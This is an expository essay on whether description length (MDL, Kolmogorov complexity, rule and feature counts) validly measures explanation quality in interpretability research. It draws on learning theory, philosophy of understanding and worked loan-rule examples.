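# Is description length a valid measure of explanation quality in interpretability research?

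## What does description length measure, and what would make it a valid measure of an explanation?

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained machine-learning model turns its inputs into outputs. The models are often neural networks, whose millions or billions of numerical weights come with no explanation of what they do. Researchers therefore write their own explanation, which may be a list of if-then rules that mimics the model, a diagram of the parts that matter for some behaviour (a circuit), or a dictionary of the features that the network represents. Several explanations usually fit the same model, and researchers commonly choose the smallest. Billa et al. (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, rated linear models by their number of non-zero coefficients and decision trees by their number of nodes, and described these counts as bounds on the mental effort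 of understanding a model. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) goes further and likens interpretability itself to description length, the number of bits needed to write something down in a code fixed in advance.

To judge this practice, we need to know what description length is and what a "better" explanation is supposed to do better.

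### Codes and bits

A code assigns each object in a set its own string of 0s and 1s, so anyone who has the code can recover the object from its string. Minimum description length theory uses prefix codes, in which no codeword is the beginning of another, as Grünwald explains in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*. If a is 0, b is 10 and c is 11, the string 01011 can only mean a, b, c, even without separators between the codewords.

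The simplest code numbers the objects. With M objects, each number takes log₂ M bits, so picking one option out of 16 takes 4 bits. A code can also use fewer bits for objects that its designer expects to see often, giving an object of probability P a length of −log₂ P bits. But at most two objects can have one-bit codewords, and at most four can have two-bit codewords. Shortening one object's codeword therefore makes another's longer, so every description length is relative to a code.

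The code must be chosen before seeing the data, because someone who has already seen a sequence can always invent a code that writes it as "1", which would show nothing. With a code chosen beforehand, the chance of compressing a run of fair coin tosses by more than k bits is below 2⁻ᵏ, which for 20 bits is less than one in a million, so compression is evidence of regularity. Grünwald compares three sequences of 10,000 binary digits. One repeats 0001 throughout, and a one-line program can print it. Another records coin tosses, and there is almost certainly no shorter way to describe it than copying it out. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s and can be compressed to roughly 7,200 bits.

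If the code is a general-purpose programming language, an object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. This is the most general notion of description length, and no program can compute it. Suppose a program of a million bits could. A slightly longer program could then use it to search through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds two million bits. But this second program would be a description of that string far shorter than two million bits, which is a contradiction. One can still compute an upper bound, since the length of any program that prints the object is one.

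Practical work therefore uses weaker codes. Grünwald says such a code should be restrictive enough that its shortest descriptions can be computed, but general enough to compress many of the patterns that look regular to us. Some regular objects will still look irregular under such a code. So a paper that compares interpretability to Kolmogorov complexity is drawing an analogy, and any figure researchers report is a length in some particular, narrower code.

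### The two-part code

The minimum description length principle (MDL), which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, turns this into a rule for choosing hypotheses. For data D, choose the hypothesis H that minimises

L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and L(D|H) the number needed to state the data once the reader has the hypothesis. Whatever the hypothesis gets wrong has to go into the second term.

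Suppose a model has approved or refused 1,000 loan applications, and a sender wants to transmit its verdicts to a receiver. Both already have the applications. Without any rule, this takes one bit per verdict, or 1,000 bits. Rules can use 16 conditions, such as "income above the median" or "has defaulted before", and naming each one takes 4 bits. One rule set uses 3 conditions and differs from the model on 20 applications. The sender can identify those 20 by numbering every way of choosing 20 applications from 1,000 and sending the number of the right one, which takes about 138 bits. Another rule set uses 12 conditions and differs on only 5 applications, which take about 43 bits to identify.

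| Rule set | Bits for the rules, L(H) | Exceptions | Bits for the exceptions, L(D\|H) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 conditions | 12 | 20 | about 138 | about 150 |
| 12 conditions | 48 | 5 | about 43 | about 91 |

The rule set that is four times as long has a much smaller total, so MDL does not mean choosing the shortest explanation. A complete code must also include the number of conditions and the number of exceptions. With the simple code for whole numbers that Grünwald gives, this adds about 14 bits to each total, so the gap stays the same.

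The more accurate rule set doesn't always have the shorter total description either. If the short rule set had left 10 exceptions instead of 20, the totals would have been about 90 and 91 bits. With only 200 applications and the original error rates, the short set would leave 4 exceptions and the longer set 1, and the short set would have the lower total, at about 38 bits to 56. Extra conditions add the same number of bits however many cases there are, while the bits saved on exceptions grow with the number of cases. Collecting more data can therefore change which rule set has the shorter total description, although neither has become easier or harder to read.

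In *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets*, Yang and van Leeuwen (2024) learn if-then rules by minimising the whole sum, which is the bits for the rules plus the bits for the data given the rules. Searching all possible rule sets is infeasible, so their algorithm uses heuristics, and the shortest total it finds may not be the shortest possible.

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, apply the formula to explanations of neural networks. The data become the model's behaviour and the hypothesis becomes the explanation, so L(H) is the complexity of the explanation and L(D|H) is the length of the corrections needed to make it match the model. They argue that a researcher who has the network can measure the mismatch directly, and so may as well set a tolerance and look for the least complex explanation within it, rather than minimise the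 sum. This changes which explanation is chosen in the loan example. If 2% disagreement is tolerable, the 3-condition set is preferred because it takes 12 bits rather than 48, but at 1% only the 12-condition set qualifies. The instruction to minimise description length is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the exceptions are included in the sum or only have to stay below a limit.

Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, state the principle as the claim that the shortest description of some data provides the best explanation of them. "Explanation" here has a statistical meaning. It is a hypothesis that captures the regularities in the data, and the mathematics does not require that a reader be able to understand it.

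### Four lengths

Discussions of "simple" models and "simple" explanations tend to run together four quantities.

- The length of the model is the number of bits needed to write down the network itself, which for a small language model with 67 million parameters, at 16 bits each, comes to about a billion.
- The length of the explanation is the number of bits in what the researcher hands over, such as the 12 or 48 bits of the loan rules.
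- The execution cost is the number of steps and the amount of memory that someone needs to apply the explanation to a case.
- The length of the proof is the length of the argument that the explanation is right, which for the loan rules means comparing them with the model on all 1,000 applications.

A low value on one measure is little evidence of low values on the others. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) gives the example of the Lorenz system, three short equations from the study of weather. The equations are fully transparent, but the behaviour they generate is complex and counterintuitive, so getting a prediction from this short description takes a lot of work.

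The 67-million-parameter model comes from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026). Their method, a form of parameter decomposition, splits a network's weights into parts, only a few of which are needed on any one input. They want short descriptions of the network's behaviour, and a heading in their discussion reads "Interpretability demands Minimum Description Length, but of what kind of description?" That question applies to the whole field. The number of weight parts used on an input is a property of the explanation, and it may differ from the number of steps in the computation those parts carry out.

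### What "quality" may mean

Explanation quality, like length, can mean several things. One is faithfulness, which is how closely the explanation matches what the model computes, both internally and in its outputs. Gauderis and colleagues adopt an existing distinction between behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, and explanatory faithfulness, where their intermediate steps match too. The exceptions in the loan example capture only behavioural faithfulness. A rule set may agree with a network on 995 of 1,000 applications but reach those answers through different steps. To detect this, a researcher has to include the network's internal activity in the data that the explanation must reproduce.

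An explanation can also be good because a person or language model can learn it easily, from little instruction or few examples. It can be easy to apply, which researchers usually test by simulation, giving someone the explanation and an input and asking what the model will output. Or it can be useful for a task, such as finding errors in a medical system. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) point out in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that different tasks require different things of an explanation. A bedside decision allows little reading time, while a scientist may spend hours on a model's output. They also expect specialists may sometimes prefer a larger model that confirms what they know over a smaller, more opaque one.

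An explanation can have some of these merits and completely lack others. A copy of the network is a perfectly faithful explanation of the network, but nobody can learn it. The rule "refuse every application" takes almost no effort to learn or apply, but it would be badly wrong for most lenders' models. Anyone who claims that shorter explanations are better therefore has to say which merit they mean, and can't treat evidence for one merit as evidence for the others without further argument.

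### What a valid proxy has to do

A complexity proxy is a countable property of an explanation, such as its number of rules or active features, that researchers use as a stand-in for how understandable the explanation is. Proxies can be useful, as body temperature is for detecting infection. Whether description length is a valid proxy depends on three requirements.

To be a valid measure of an explanation, description length must track how well people learn or apply it, with shorter explanations doing better by enough to matter. There is reason not to assume this. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) argues that switching to a simpler type of model is neither necessary nor sufficient for users to understand the model. Its example is the linear model, a plain weighted sum, which can be more opaque than a deep network if the quantities it adds up are convoluted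 enough. On this view, an explanation needs to be simple in terms of concepts the user already has.

A valid proxy must also track its target for the right reason. If the short rule sets in a study happened to use familiar conditions such as age and income, while the long ones used obscure financial ratios, length would predict understanding even if familiarity were the only cause. A method that shortened rules by choosing obscure ratios would then improve its score while making the rules harder to understand. One safeguard is to start from a theory of what readers find hard. *Unpacking Interpretability* (2026), which studies solutions to bin-packing problems, chooses its measures this way: closeness to a familiar packing rule, bins that hold few items and are nearly full or nearly empty, and an ordering that a short rule such as "largest first" can summarize. Each has a separate rationale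 in the psychology of heuristics, memory load or perception, and the paper doesn't claim that the list is complete. Such a rationale makes a proxy more credible, but only a test with readers can show that it applies.

The hardest requirement is that the proxy must still track its target when someone optimises it. Among explanations that people wrote for a reader, shorter ones may well be clearer. But an algorithm that searches millions of candidates for the shortest selects only for length, so it will favour short explanations even when they are unclear. For example, it can reduce the number of rules by merging several into one sprawling rule, or reduce the number of conditions by combining ten of them into one named feature.

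Gauderis and colleagues formalize this danger by dividing an explanation's complexity in two. Representation complexity is the number of bits needed to write down the parts of the decomposed model and their wiring. Interpretation complexity is the difficulty of relating those parts to human concepts. Compressing the model then improves the explanation only if it reduces representation complexity by at least as much as it increases interpretation complexity. They prove that compression always meets this condition under a code in which a shorter representation never has higher interpretation complexity. The proof is sound, but someone still has to show that a given code has this property, which is the tracking requirement again. Nobody knows how to compute interpretation complexity, and Gauderis and colleagues call it subjective and work on representation complexity instead.

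### How researchers count, and what the counts presuppose

Few studies report the size of an explanation in bits. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) keeps an online catalogue of measures for explanations, and its entry on size lists what researchers count instead.

| Form of explanation | What researchers count |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | depth, nodes or leaves |
| Rule set | rules, or conditions per rule |
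| Graph | nodes and edges |
| Scores for input features | features above a threshold, or how concentrated the scores are |
| Set of examples | examples |
| Text | words or sentences |
| Any of these | file size in bytes |

Researchers who work with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite another network's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary, also count the active features. File size is the closest of these measures to a description length, since a compressed file is a message in a specific code. The other counts become lengths only after someone decides how many bits each item takes. In the loan example, a condition takes 4 bits because there are 16 to choose from. With a thousand, it would take about 10.

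Models with the same number of parameters can also differ in complexity. Grünwald reports an experiment by Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt on two laws from psychophysics, Fechner's and Stevens'. Both relate the physical intensity of a stimulus to its perceived intensity, and both have two adjustable parameters. The experimenters generated many small samples from Fechner's law and fitted both laws to each sample. Stevens' law still fitted better in 67% of the trials. It is more flexible than Fechner's, and a modern version of MDL accounts for that difference, while a parameter count does not.

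An explanation's length also depends on what counts as part of it. Yang and van Leeuwen give the example of a rule that flights leaving a large hub between 17:00 and 21:00 have a 35% chance of delay. Counting conditions per rule gives two. But if the rule comes second in an ordered list, after a rule about snow in winter, it covers only the flights that the snow rule did not, so a reader has to keep four conditions in mind. Decision trees have the opposite problem. The whole tree is compact as a diagram because its branches share conditions, but a single path through it may include conditions that don't affect which cases it covers.

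Bits have one advantage over all these counts in that they provide a common unit. Billa et al. compare linear models only with linear models and trees only with trees, because they see no way to compare interpretability across such different kinds of model. Doshi-Velez and Kim raised the same difficulty in 2017, when they asked how to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few prototypes (typical examples). Description length always makes such comparisons possible, but experiments would have to test whether people agree with the results.

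Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three kinds of evaluation, which can be used to specify the experiments. Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with the people who will use it, doing their real work, such as doctors making diagnoses. Human-grounded evaluation gives people simpler tasks, in which they choose the better of two explanations, predict a model's output, or say what change to the input would alter that output. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and scores explanations by a formal proxy. Description length and every count in the table above are functionally-grounded measures.

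They accept functionally-grounded evaluation for methods that are still immature and for cases where experiments on people would be unethical. Otherwise they consider it most appropriate once other work, such as human-grounded experiments, has validated the kind of model or penalty in question. They note that a paper showing that its method yields sparser models than rival methods relies on the assumption that experiments have already shown sparsity to be desirable. They also hypothesize about which properties of an explanation such experiments would find important. They call the basic units of an explanation "cognitive chunks" and list the number of chunks, what kind of thing each chunk is, whether the chunks form a hierarchy, how they combine, and how well people cope with any uncertainty in them. The usual counts record only the number of chunks. A length in bits can also reflect the other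 properties, but only to the extent that the designer of the code made the length depend on them.

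## Why would a shorter explanation be a better one?

Even if we can measure an explanation's length in bits, we still need a reason to prefer a shorter one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* separates the problem of saying what makes one theory simpler than another from the problem of justifying a preference for the simpler one. The three main attempts to justify this preference claim that shorter hypotheses predict new cases more reliably, that understanding is a form of compression, and that simplicity is a sign of truth.

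### Predicting new cases

Statistical learning theory is the mathematics of how well a rule fitted to a sample will do on cases outside it. It supplies this argument:

1. We want an explanation that also holds for inputs we haven't checked.
2. If two hypotheses fit the checked inputs equally well, the shorter one comes with a better guarantee for the unchecked ones.
3. So, other things being equal, we should choose the shorter one.

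The second premise rests on a result known as the Occam bound. Fix a prefix code for hypotheses before seeing the data, and let L be the number of bits it gives to a hypothesis. Then draw n cases independently from one source. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in the code satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

The training error is the share of the n cases that the hypothesis gets wrong, and the true error is the chance that it will be wrong on a new case from the same source.

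The proof starts with Hoeffding's inequality. For one hypothesis chosen in advance, the chance that the true error exceeds the training error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). But we choose our hypothesis after looking at the data, and if there are many candidates, some will fit well by luck. The guarantee therefore has to cover all of them at once. We can let δ be the total chance of failure we allow and give each hypothesis a share of δ × 2⁻ᴸ. In a prefix code, the values of 2⁻ᴸ add up to at most 1, so the shares total at most δ. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to a hypothesis's share and solving for ε gives the square root in the bound. Longer hypotheses get smaller shares, so they need a larger ε.

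With 10,000 cases and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.06 for a hypothesis of 100 bits and 0.19 for one of 1,000 bits.

In the loan example, an error is a disagreement with the model. The 12-bit rule set disagreed on 2% of 1,000 applications, and the 48-bit set disagreed on 0.5%. If we count only the bits for the conditions, the true error is guaranteed to be at most about 9.5% for the short set and about 14% for the long one. So the short set has the better guarantee, although the long set had the shorter total description. At the same error rates, the long set would have the better guarantee above about 16,000 applications. But these are worst-case guarantees, and a looser guarantee isn't evidence of a higher error. The long set's true error may well be close to 0.5%.

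Interpretability researchers also need this guarantee less than most people who fit rules to data, because they have the model and can often run it on fresh inputs. If they choose an explanation first and then test it on 10,000 fresh inputs, L drops out of the formula and the margin is about 0.012, however long the explanation is. A short explanation helps mainly when inputs are scarce, as patient records may be.

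A bigger problem for the argument is that L can be unrelated to how much a person has to read. The proof requires only that the prefix code be fixed in advance. Suppose a researcher lists 16 rule sets before seeing the data, each of which takes 1,000 bits to write out. A code for that list can number them with 4 bits each, which reduces the margin from 0.19 to about 0.017, but the reader still has to read 1,000 bits. A code could also give a one-bit codeword to a particular network with a billion weights. The bound therefore supports shortness as an aid to prediction, but not to understanding.

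In *Beyond Occam's Razor*, the computer scientist Domingos estimates a hypothesis's error on new cases from the steps an algorithm took to find it. He reports that two versions of this method significantly improved the accuracy of a rule learner. So the same rule can have different expected errors depending on how the algorithm found it, even though its length is the same.

Learning theory contains a more robust argument for simplicity, but it concerns classes of hypotheses. Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, measures the simplicity of a class by its VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. For example, the class of all rules of the form "approve if income is above t" has a VC dimension of 1, because it contains rules that approve and rules that refuse any single applicant, but none that approves the poorer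 of two applicants and refuses the richer. The lower the VC dimension, the fewer examples we need before the rule that fits them best is probably close to the best in the class. Individual rules in a simple class can still be very long, since t might have a thousand decimal places.

The best rule in a simple class may also be a bad one. If a lender's model relies mostly on past defaults, no income threshold will match it well. Sterkenburg accepts this, and says our prior knowledge must limit how far we favor simplicity. A sequel with the same main title, *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026), extends the argument to regularization, which gives up some fit for simplicity. It acknowledges that this dependence on prior assumptions makes simplicity harder to justify without begging the question.

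*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) makes a similar complaint about a theorem in Blumer and colleagues' 1987 paper "Occam's Razor". The theorem is sound, but it concerns whether algorithms that find a nearly simplest hypothesis can learn efficiently. It doesn't justify preferring the simpler of two hypotheses that fit the data equally well.

In 1999 Domingos separated two claims that are both called Occam's razor. The first is that if two models have the same error on new cases, we should prefer the simpler one because simplicity is desirable in itself. The second is that if two models have the same training error, the simpler one will probably do better on new cases. He accepted the first, which he regarded as a preference for comprehensible models, and rejected the second as a general principle on theoretical and empirical grounds. Interpretability researchers don't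 need the second claim, because their goal is comprehensibility. But they do need a reason to think that shorter explanations are more comprehensible.

### Understanding as compression

One possible reason is that explaining means unifying, a view that the philosophers of science Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher developed in the 1970s and 1980s. Friedman held that science helps us understand the world by reducing the number of independent facts we have to accept as given. Kitcher held that it does so by deriving many conclusions from a few patterns of argument. Newton's laws, for example, cover both falling apples and orbiting planets with the same few principles.

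Logic is an awkward case for this view. A single connective, the Sheffer stroke, can replace all the usual ones ("and", "or", "if", "not"), where p|q means "not both p and q". A system built on it has fewer basic terms and so is more unified. But "p or q" becomes (p|p)|(q|q), and "if p then q" becomes p|(q|q). The philosopher Paul Humphreys objected that such systems aid understanding much less than systems with more connectives do.

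Wilkenfeld (2019), in *Understanding as Compression*, applies the idea of economy to how a person mentally represents what they understand. On his account, one person understands something better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a smaller accurate representation. He measures size with MDL's two-part code. What counts as useful depends on the context. When someone is marking an exam, for example, knowing which fonts a logic textbook uses doesn't count towards understanding logic.

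Wilkenfeld illustrates this with a fellow student who memorised a long proof about a Sheffer-stroke system for an exam. Forgetting even one trivial step would have left the student lost. An experienced logician remembers the system's rules and the proof's general strategy, and can work out the rest. Wilkenfeld says most people memorise the Sheffer-stroke system rather than compress it. He argues that the stroke's unfamiliarity is not the only problem, because Frege's logic used only "not" and "if", which everyone knows, and later systems with more rules for ordinary reasoning still seem to have advanced understanding.

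To get from here to a preference for short explanations, we need a further premise about what explanations are for:

1. Understanding something means being able to generate a lot of useful information about it from a small mental representation.
2. A better explanation gives its reader more understanding.
3. So if two explanations let a reader generate the same information, the better one is the one that leaves the smaller representation in the reader's mind.

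The conclusion is about what the reader has to store, which may differ a lot from what the researcher writes down. Wilkenfeld describes telling his six-year-old daughter that he was late because a meeting ran long. This tells her why he was late. His spouse, who has sat through meetings, can also work out what might have made it run over and how he probably felt. The explanation is the same length for both, but his spouse understands more because she already knows what meetings are like.

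Another objection is that many compressed things explain nothing. A zip file of a network's weights takes fewer bits than the weights, and a computer can recover every weight from it, but nobody would read it to find out how the network works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, raise this example and answer that explanations are the kind of compression that facilitates understanding. That seems right, but it can't help someone who wants to use description length to measure understanding, because they would already have to know which compressions facilitate it.

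Wilkenfeld answers that what counts is whether a person can rebuild the information from the compressed form, and people can't run a decompression algorithm in their heads. This raises the suspicion that only usefulness matters, not compression. He replies that understanding involves applying what we have to new cases, so how much we can produce relative to how much we store must matter. Someone who can derive one new consequence from a theory is worse off than someone who can derive whole new proofs from it.

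I think this reply rescues compression as a part of understanding, but only among explanations that the reader can already use. -- 

We can't tell from length alone which those are. He also points out that the world is complicated and the mind limited, so whatever we have in our heads when we understand something must be simpler than the thing itself. This means that an explanation has to be small enough to fit in our heads, but not that the smallest one that fits is the best.

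Wilkenfeld also considers 22 data points scattered around a quadratic curve. A tenth-degree polynomial that fits them closely takes less space to write down than the quadratic plus the exact error at each point. He concedes that, on his account, the polynomial gives more understanding to someone who cares only about these 22 points, while the quadratic is better for understanding how they fit into the wider world. Similarly, the best compression of a model's decisions on a fixed set of loan applications may be a poor guide to its decisions on applicants in general.

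Some philosophers would add that length leaves out structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that we can know an isolated fact, such as that it is raining, but the things we understand seem more structured and interconnected. *Compressing Graphs* combines length and structure by modelling the content of understanding as a compressible graph. If that is correct, an explanation shortened by dropping the connections between its parts may lose what the reader most needed.

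### Simplicity as one virtue among several

The remaining argument is that we should prefer explanations that are more likely to be true, and that simpler explanations are more likely to be true, other things being equal. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi make this argument part of a framework of "explanatory virtues", by which they mean properties that reliably indicate truth. They wanted a principled way to choose between rival explanations because two teams had published explanations of the same model that both looked valid but contradicted each other.

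An explanation must first qualify as mechanistic, which means it must be about the model itself, refer to real things inside it, trace causes step by step and make testable predictions. The virtues then rank the explanations that qualify. Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw them from Bayesian statistics, the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, the physicist David Deutsch, and the "nomological" tradition, which explains events by general laws.

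| Tradition | Virtue | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | Accuracy | The observed data are probable if the explanation is true |
| Bayesian | Precision | The explanation rules out much of what might have happened |
| Bayesian | Prior | The explanation is probable given background theory |
| Bayesian | Descriptiveness, co-explanation | The parts of accuracy that come from single data points and from linking them |
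| Bayesian | Power, unification | The same two parts of precision |
| Kuhn | Consistency | It contains no contradictions |
| Kuhn | Simplicity | It is small, on one of three measures |
| Kuhn | Fruitfulness | It succeeds on data that its makers didn't have |
| Deutsch | Falsifiability | Some observation could refute it |
| Deutsch | Being hard to vary | Changing its details makes it worse |
| Nomological | Lawfulness | It appeals to general principles |

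The three measures of simplicity are parsimony (the number of entities the explanation posits), conciseness (its description length) and Kolmogorov complexity. The scoring guide gives full marks to methods that use conciseness or Kolmogorov complexity and partial marks to those that use parsimony, because counting entities treats intricate and simple ones alike. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues for choosing between explanations. They also say it is still an open question how to characterise simplicity for interpretability.

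Description length also appears in the framework under other names, such as co-explanation. Suppose a coin lands heads ten times, and the explanation is that it has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. Each toss taken singly has a probability of 1/2, and multiplying these gives 1/1,024, but the whole run has a probability of 1/2. Co-explanation is the logarithm of the ratio between these two results, which is 9 bits. Encoding the tosses together instead of one at a time saves the same number of bits.

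The definition of being hard to vary is closer still. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small change to it would increase

log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E.

If we measure complexity by description length and take logarithms to base 2, this is the two-part code with its sign reversed.

An example adapted from Deutsch shows why length alone can't measure the quality of an explanation. The Greeks explained winter by the sadness of the goddess Demeter while her daughter is in the underworld. We could replace Demeter with another goddess and make the same predictions, so the myth is easy to vary. The tilt of the Earth's axis is a much better explanation, because each detail helps explain winter. But if the data are only temperature records from Athens, the rule "it gets cold around January every year" is shorter than either explanation and predicts about as well, even though it doesn't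 explain why winter comes. The framework excludes this rule by separately requiring explanations to trace causes, which description length doesn't measure.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the framework to four interpretability methods, asking which virtues each method rewards.

- Clustering groups inputs and explains each by a typical member of its group. Researchers can control its simplicity through the number of groups, and its predictions are testable, but it doesn't trace causes.
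- Sparse autoencoders do well on accuracy and usually pursue simplicity in the weaker form, by limiting the number of active features. They may be too easy to vary, because some features have little effect on the network's output and researchers can enlarge the dictionary without a clear justification.
- Circuits trace causes and make testable predictions. They do poorly on unification and lawfulness, since researchers mostly study one circuit at a time.
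- Compact proofs turn an explanation into a formal guarantee of a network's performance. They satisfy many of the virtues, but nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees this way for much larger models.

These ratings are the authors' judgements of what the methods aim for, and no readers took part. The high rating for compact proofs is also based on a different measure of length from the other ratings. For compact proofs, "simplicity" means how little computation it takes to check the proof, which is a property of the proof and not of the explanation it started from.

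In an appendix, Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest one more virtue, local decodability, which means that a reader can look up one part of an explanation without unpacking all of it. They say that a compressed explanation without this property takes a lot of computation to consult and isn't useful for human understanding. This is a more specific account of what is wrong with the zip file, and it implies that shortening an explanation can make it worse.

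A further question is whether simplicity indicates truth. In *Dimensions of Explanatory Value in NLP Models*, van Deemter (2023) describes a Bayesian approach in which a model's probability before any evidence depends on the length of its encoding. Giving shorter models a higher initial probability favours them when the evidence is equal, but this assumes the preference for simplicity without justifying it. Van Deemter also cites the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder's question of why nature should care about simplicity.

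If training favours simple functions, as the title of *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* suggests, then a short description of a network's behaviour is more likely to be right than a long one. But a network can compute a simple function in a roundabout way, so the shortest account of its outputs may be wrong about its internal steps. This reason for preferring short explanations therefore supports their behavioural faithfulness much more than their explanatory faithfulness.

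The virtues can also conflict. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a complete record of a network's computation, like a copy of the network, is accurate but far too complex. Conspiracy theories have a similar fault, because they need many ad hoc assumptions to link many odd facts. Van Deemter describes a case where the simpler of two models does worse. Both predict which properties speakers mention when they pick out an object, as in "the ball that is red". The simpler model fits in two equations and assumes that speakers favour properties that rule out many other objects. The other takes about a page of pseudo-code and allows for speakers preferring some properties and saying more than they need to. In an experiment, the longer model's descriptions were closer to people's.

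For such conflicts, Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend looking for explanations on the Pareto frontier, where no rival is better on one virtue without being worse on another. Both loan rule sets are on it if they are the only candidates, since one is shorter and the other more accurate. To choose between them, we need an exchange rate between brevity and accuracy. Under MDL, one bit of rules counts the same as one bit of exceptions, which is the correct rate for someone who wants to transmit the model's verdicts in as few bits as possible. These arguments don't establish whether a loan officer trying to understand the model would read 36 more bits of rules to be rid of 15 exceptions.

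## In whose language should the length be counted?

The loan rules took 12 and 48 bits because the sender and receiver shared a list of 16 conditions. A different list would have given the same rules different lengths and could have changed which was shorter.

### One rule in two vocabularies

Suppose the list includes "income above the median" and "owns a home". Each mention of a condition takes 5 bits, 4 to name it and 1 to say whether it must be true or false. For simplicity, the words "and" and "or" take none. The rule "approve homeowners" then takes 5 bits. Another rule approves people who have both a high income and a home, or neither. It mentions each condition twice, so it takes 20 bits.

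We can call the people in this second group "matched" and replace "owns a home" on the list with "matched". The list still has 16 entries and can still express both rules. But we now have to describe a homeowner as someone who has a high income and is matched, or who has a low income and isn't.

| Rule | List with "owns a home" | List with "matched" |
|---|---|---|
| Approve homeowners | 5 bits | 20 bits |
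| Approve matched applicants | 20 bits | 5 bits |

We can't dismiss "matched" as artificial just because we had to define it using income and home ownership. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed why in the mid-twentieth century. For some future date t, an object is "grue" if someone observes it before t and it is green, or if nobody observes it before t and it is blue. "Bleen" is the same with the colours swapped. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. So "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colours for emeralds first observed after t.

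The green hypothesis is shorter in English because "grue" needs a definition that mentions a date. But someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would need the date to define "green", as grue if observed before t and bleen otherwise. If both speakers choose the hypothesis that is shorter in their own language, they will make opposite predictions from the same emeralds. Goodman's solution was to prefer "green" because people have a long record of using it to make predictions, which is a fact about the speakers' history that we can't find by counting symbols.

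### How much can the language matter?

The invariance theorem limits the damage. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin each proved it independently in the 1960s. For any two general-purpose programming languages A and B, there is a number c such that

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c

for every object x, where K_A(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x with A as the language. The number c depends on the two languages but not on x.

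We can prove this by putting an interpreter for language B, written in A, in front of the shortest program for x in B. The result is a program in A that outputs x, so K_A(x) can exceed K_B(x) by at most the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

The same is true in the loan example if rule writers may add definitions. A rule set that uses "matched" ten times takes 50 bits with the list that contains the word. With the other list, it takes 200 bits if we spell out the condition each time, but only about 70 if we define "matched" once for 20 bits and then use the word. With that definition, the difference between the two lists stays at about 20 bits however often the rule set uses the word.

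Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, quote Kolmogorov's 1965 view that complexity estimates in different reasonable languages would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. The complexity of the text of *War and Peace* would then have practically a single value.

The choice of language matters more for short descriptions, and most explanations of a model are short. Suppose changing the language alters a description's length by at most c = 1,000 bits. That is one part in eight million for a gigabyte of weights, which is 8 billion bits, but five times the length of a 200-bit rule.

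Comparisons are even less certain, because the new language may add 1,000 bits to one explanation and remove 1,000 from the other. The theorem therefore guarantees that the shorter explanation stays shorter only if the lengths differ by more than 2,000 bits. The loan rules differ by 36 bits, and their totals with exceptions by 59, so the theorem guarantees neither ordering.

The constant may also be much larger than 1,000. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) points out that we can give any fixed string whatever complexity we like by constructing a suitable language. It suggests looking for a set of "natural" languages between which the constant stays small. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) also warns that the constant can be arbitrarily large in practice, which greatly affects short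 strings.

The theorem covers only languages that can express any computation, and many formats for explanations can't. One such format allows only lists of conditions joined by "and", with "or" between the lists. In this format, a rule that applies when an odd number of 10 conditions are true needs 512 lists of 10 conditions, or 5,120 mentions of conditions. If the vocabulary includes "an odd number of", the rule needs only 10 mentions. With 20 conditions, the numbers are about 10 million and 20. The difference keeps growing as conditions are added, so no constant bounds it.

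Statisticians faced this problem early. Grünwald reports that the first publications on MDL recommended a code for hypotheses that minimizes the worst-case total length over all possible data. This makes the choice of code less arbitrary for someone who wants to compress data, but it ignores which words a reader knows, which matters more for an explanation.

### Counting in the reader's concepts

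One proposal is to count only what the reader doesn't already have. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define conciseness this way, as the number of bits in an explanation under a background theory B. Kolmogorov's theory has a similar notion, conditional complexity K(x|y), which is the length of the shortest program that outputs x given y as input. If y is everything an English speaker knows, "green" is short and "grue" is long, as we wanted.

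The length of an explanation depends on what the reader already knows. Chess players have words such as "fork", an attack on two pieces at once, and "pin", an attack on a piece that can't move without exposing a more valuable one. An explanation that takes six words for a grandmaster may take a paragraph for a beginner. A researcher who reports a single length has therefore assumed a particular reader, even if the paper doesn't mention one.

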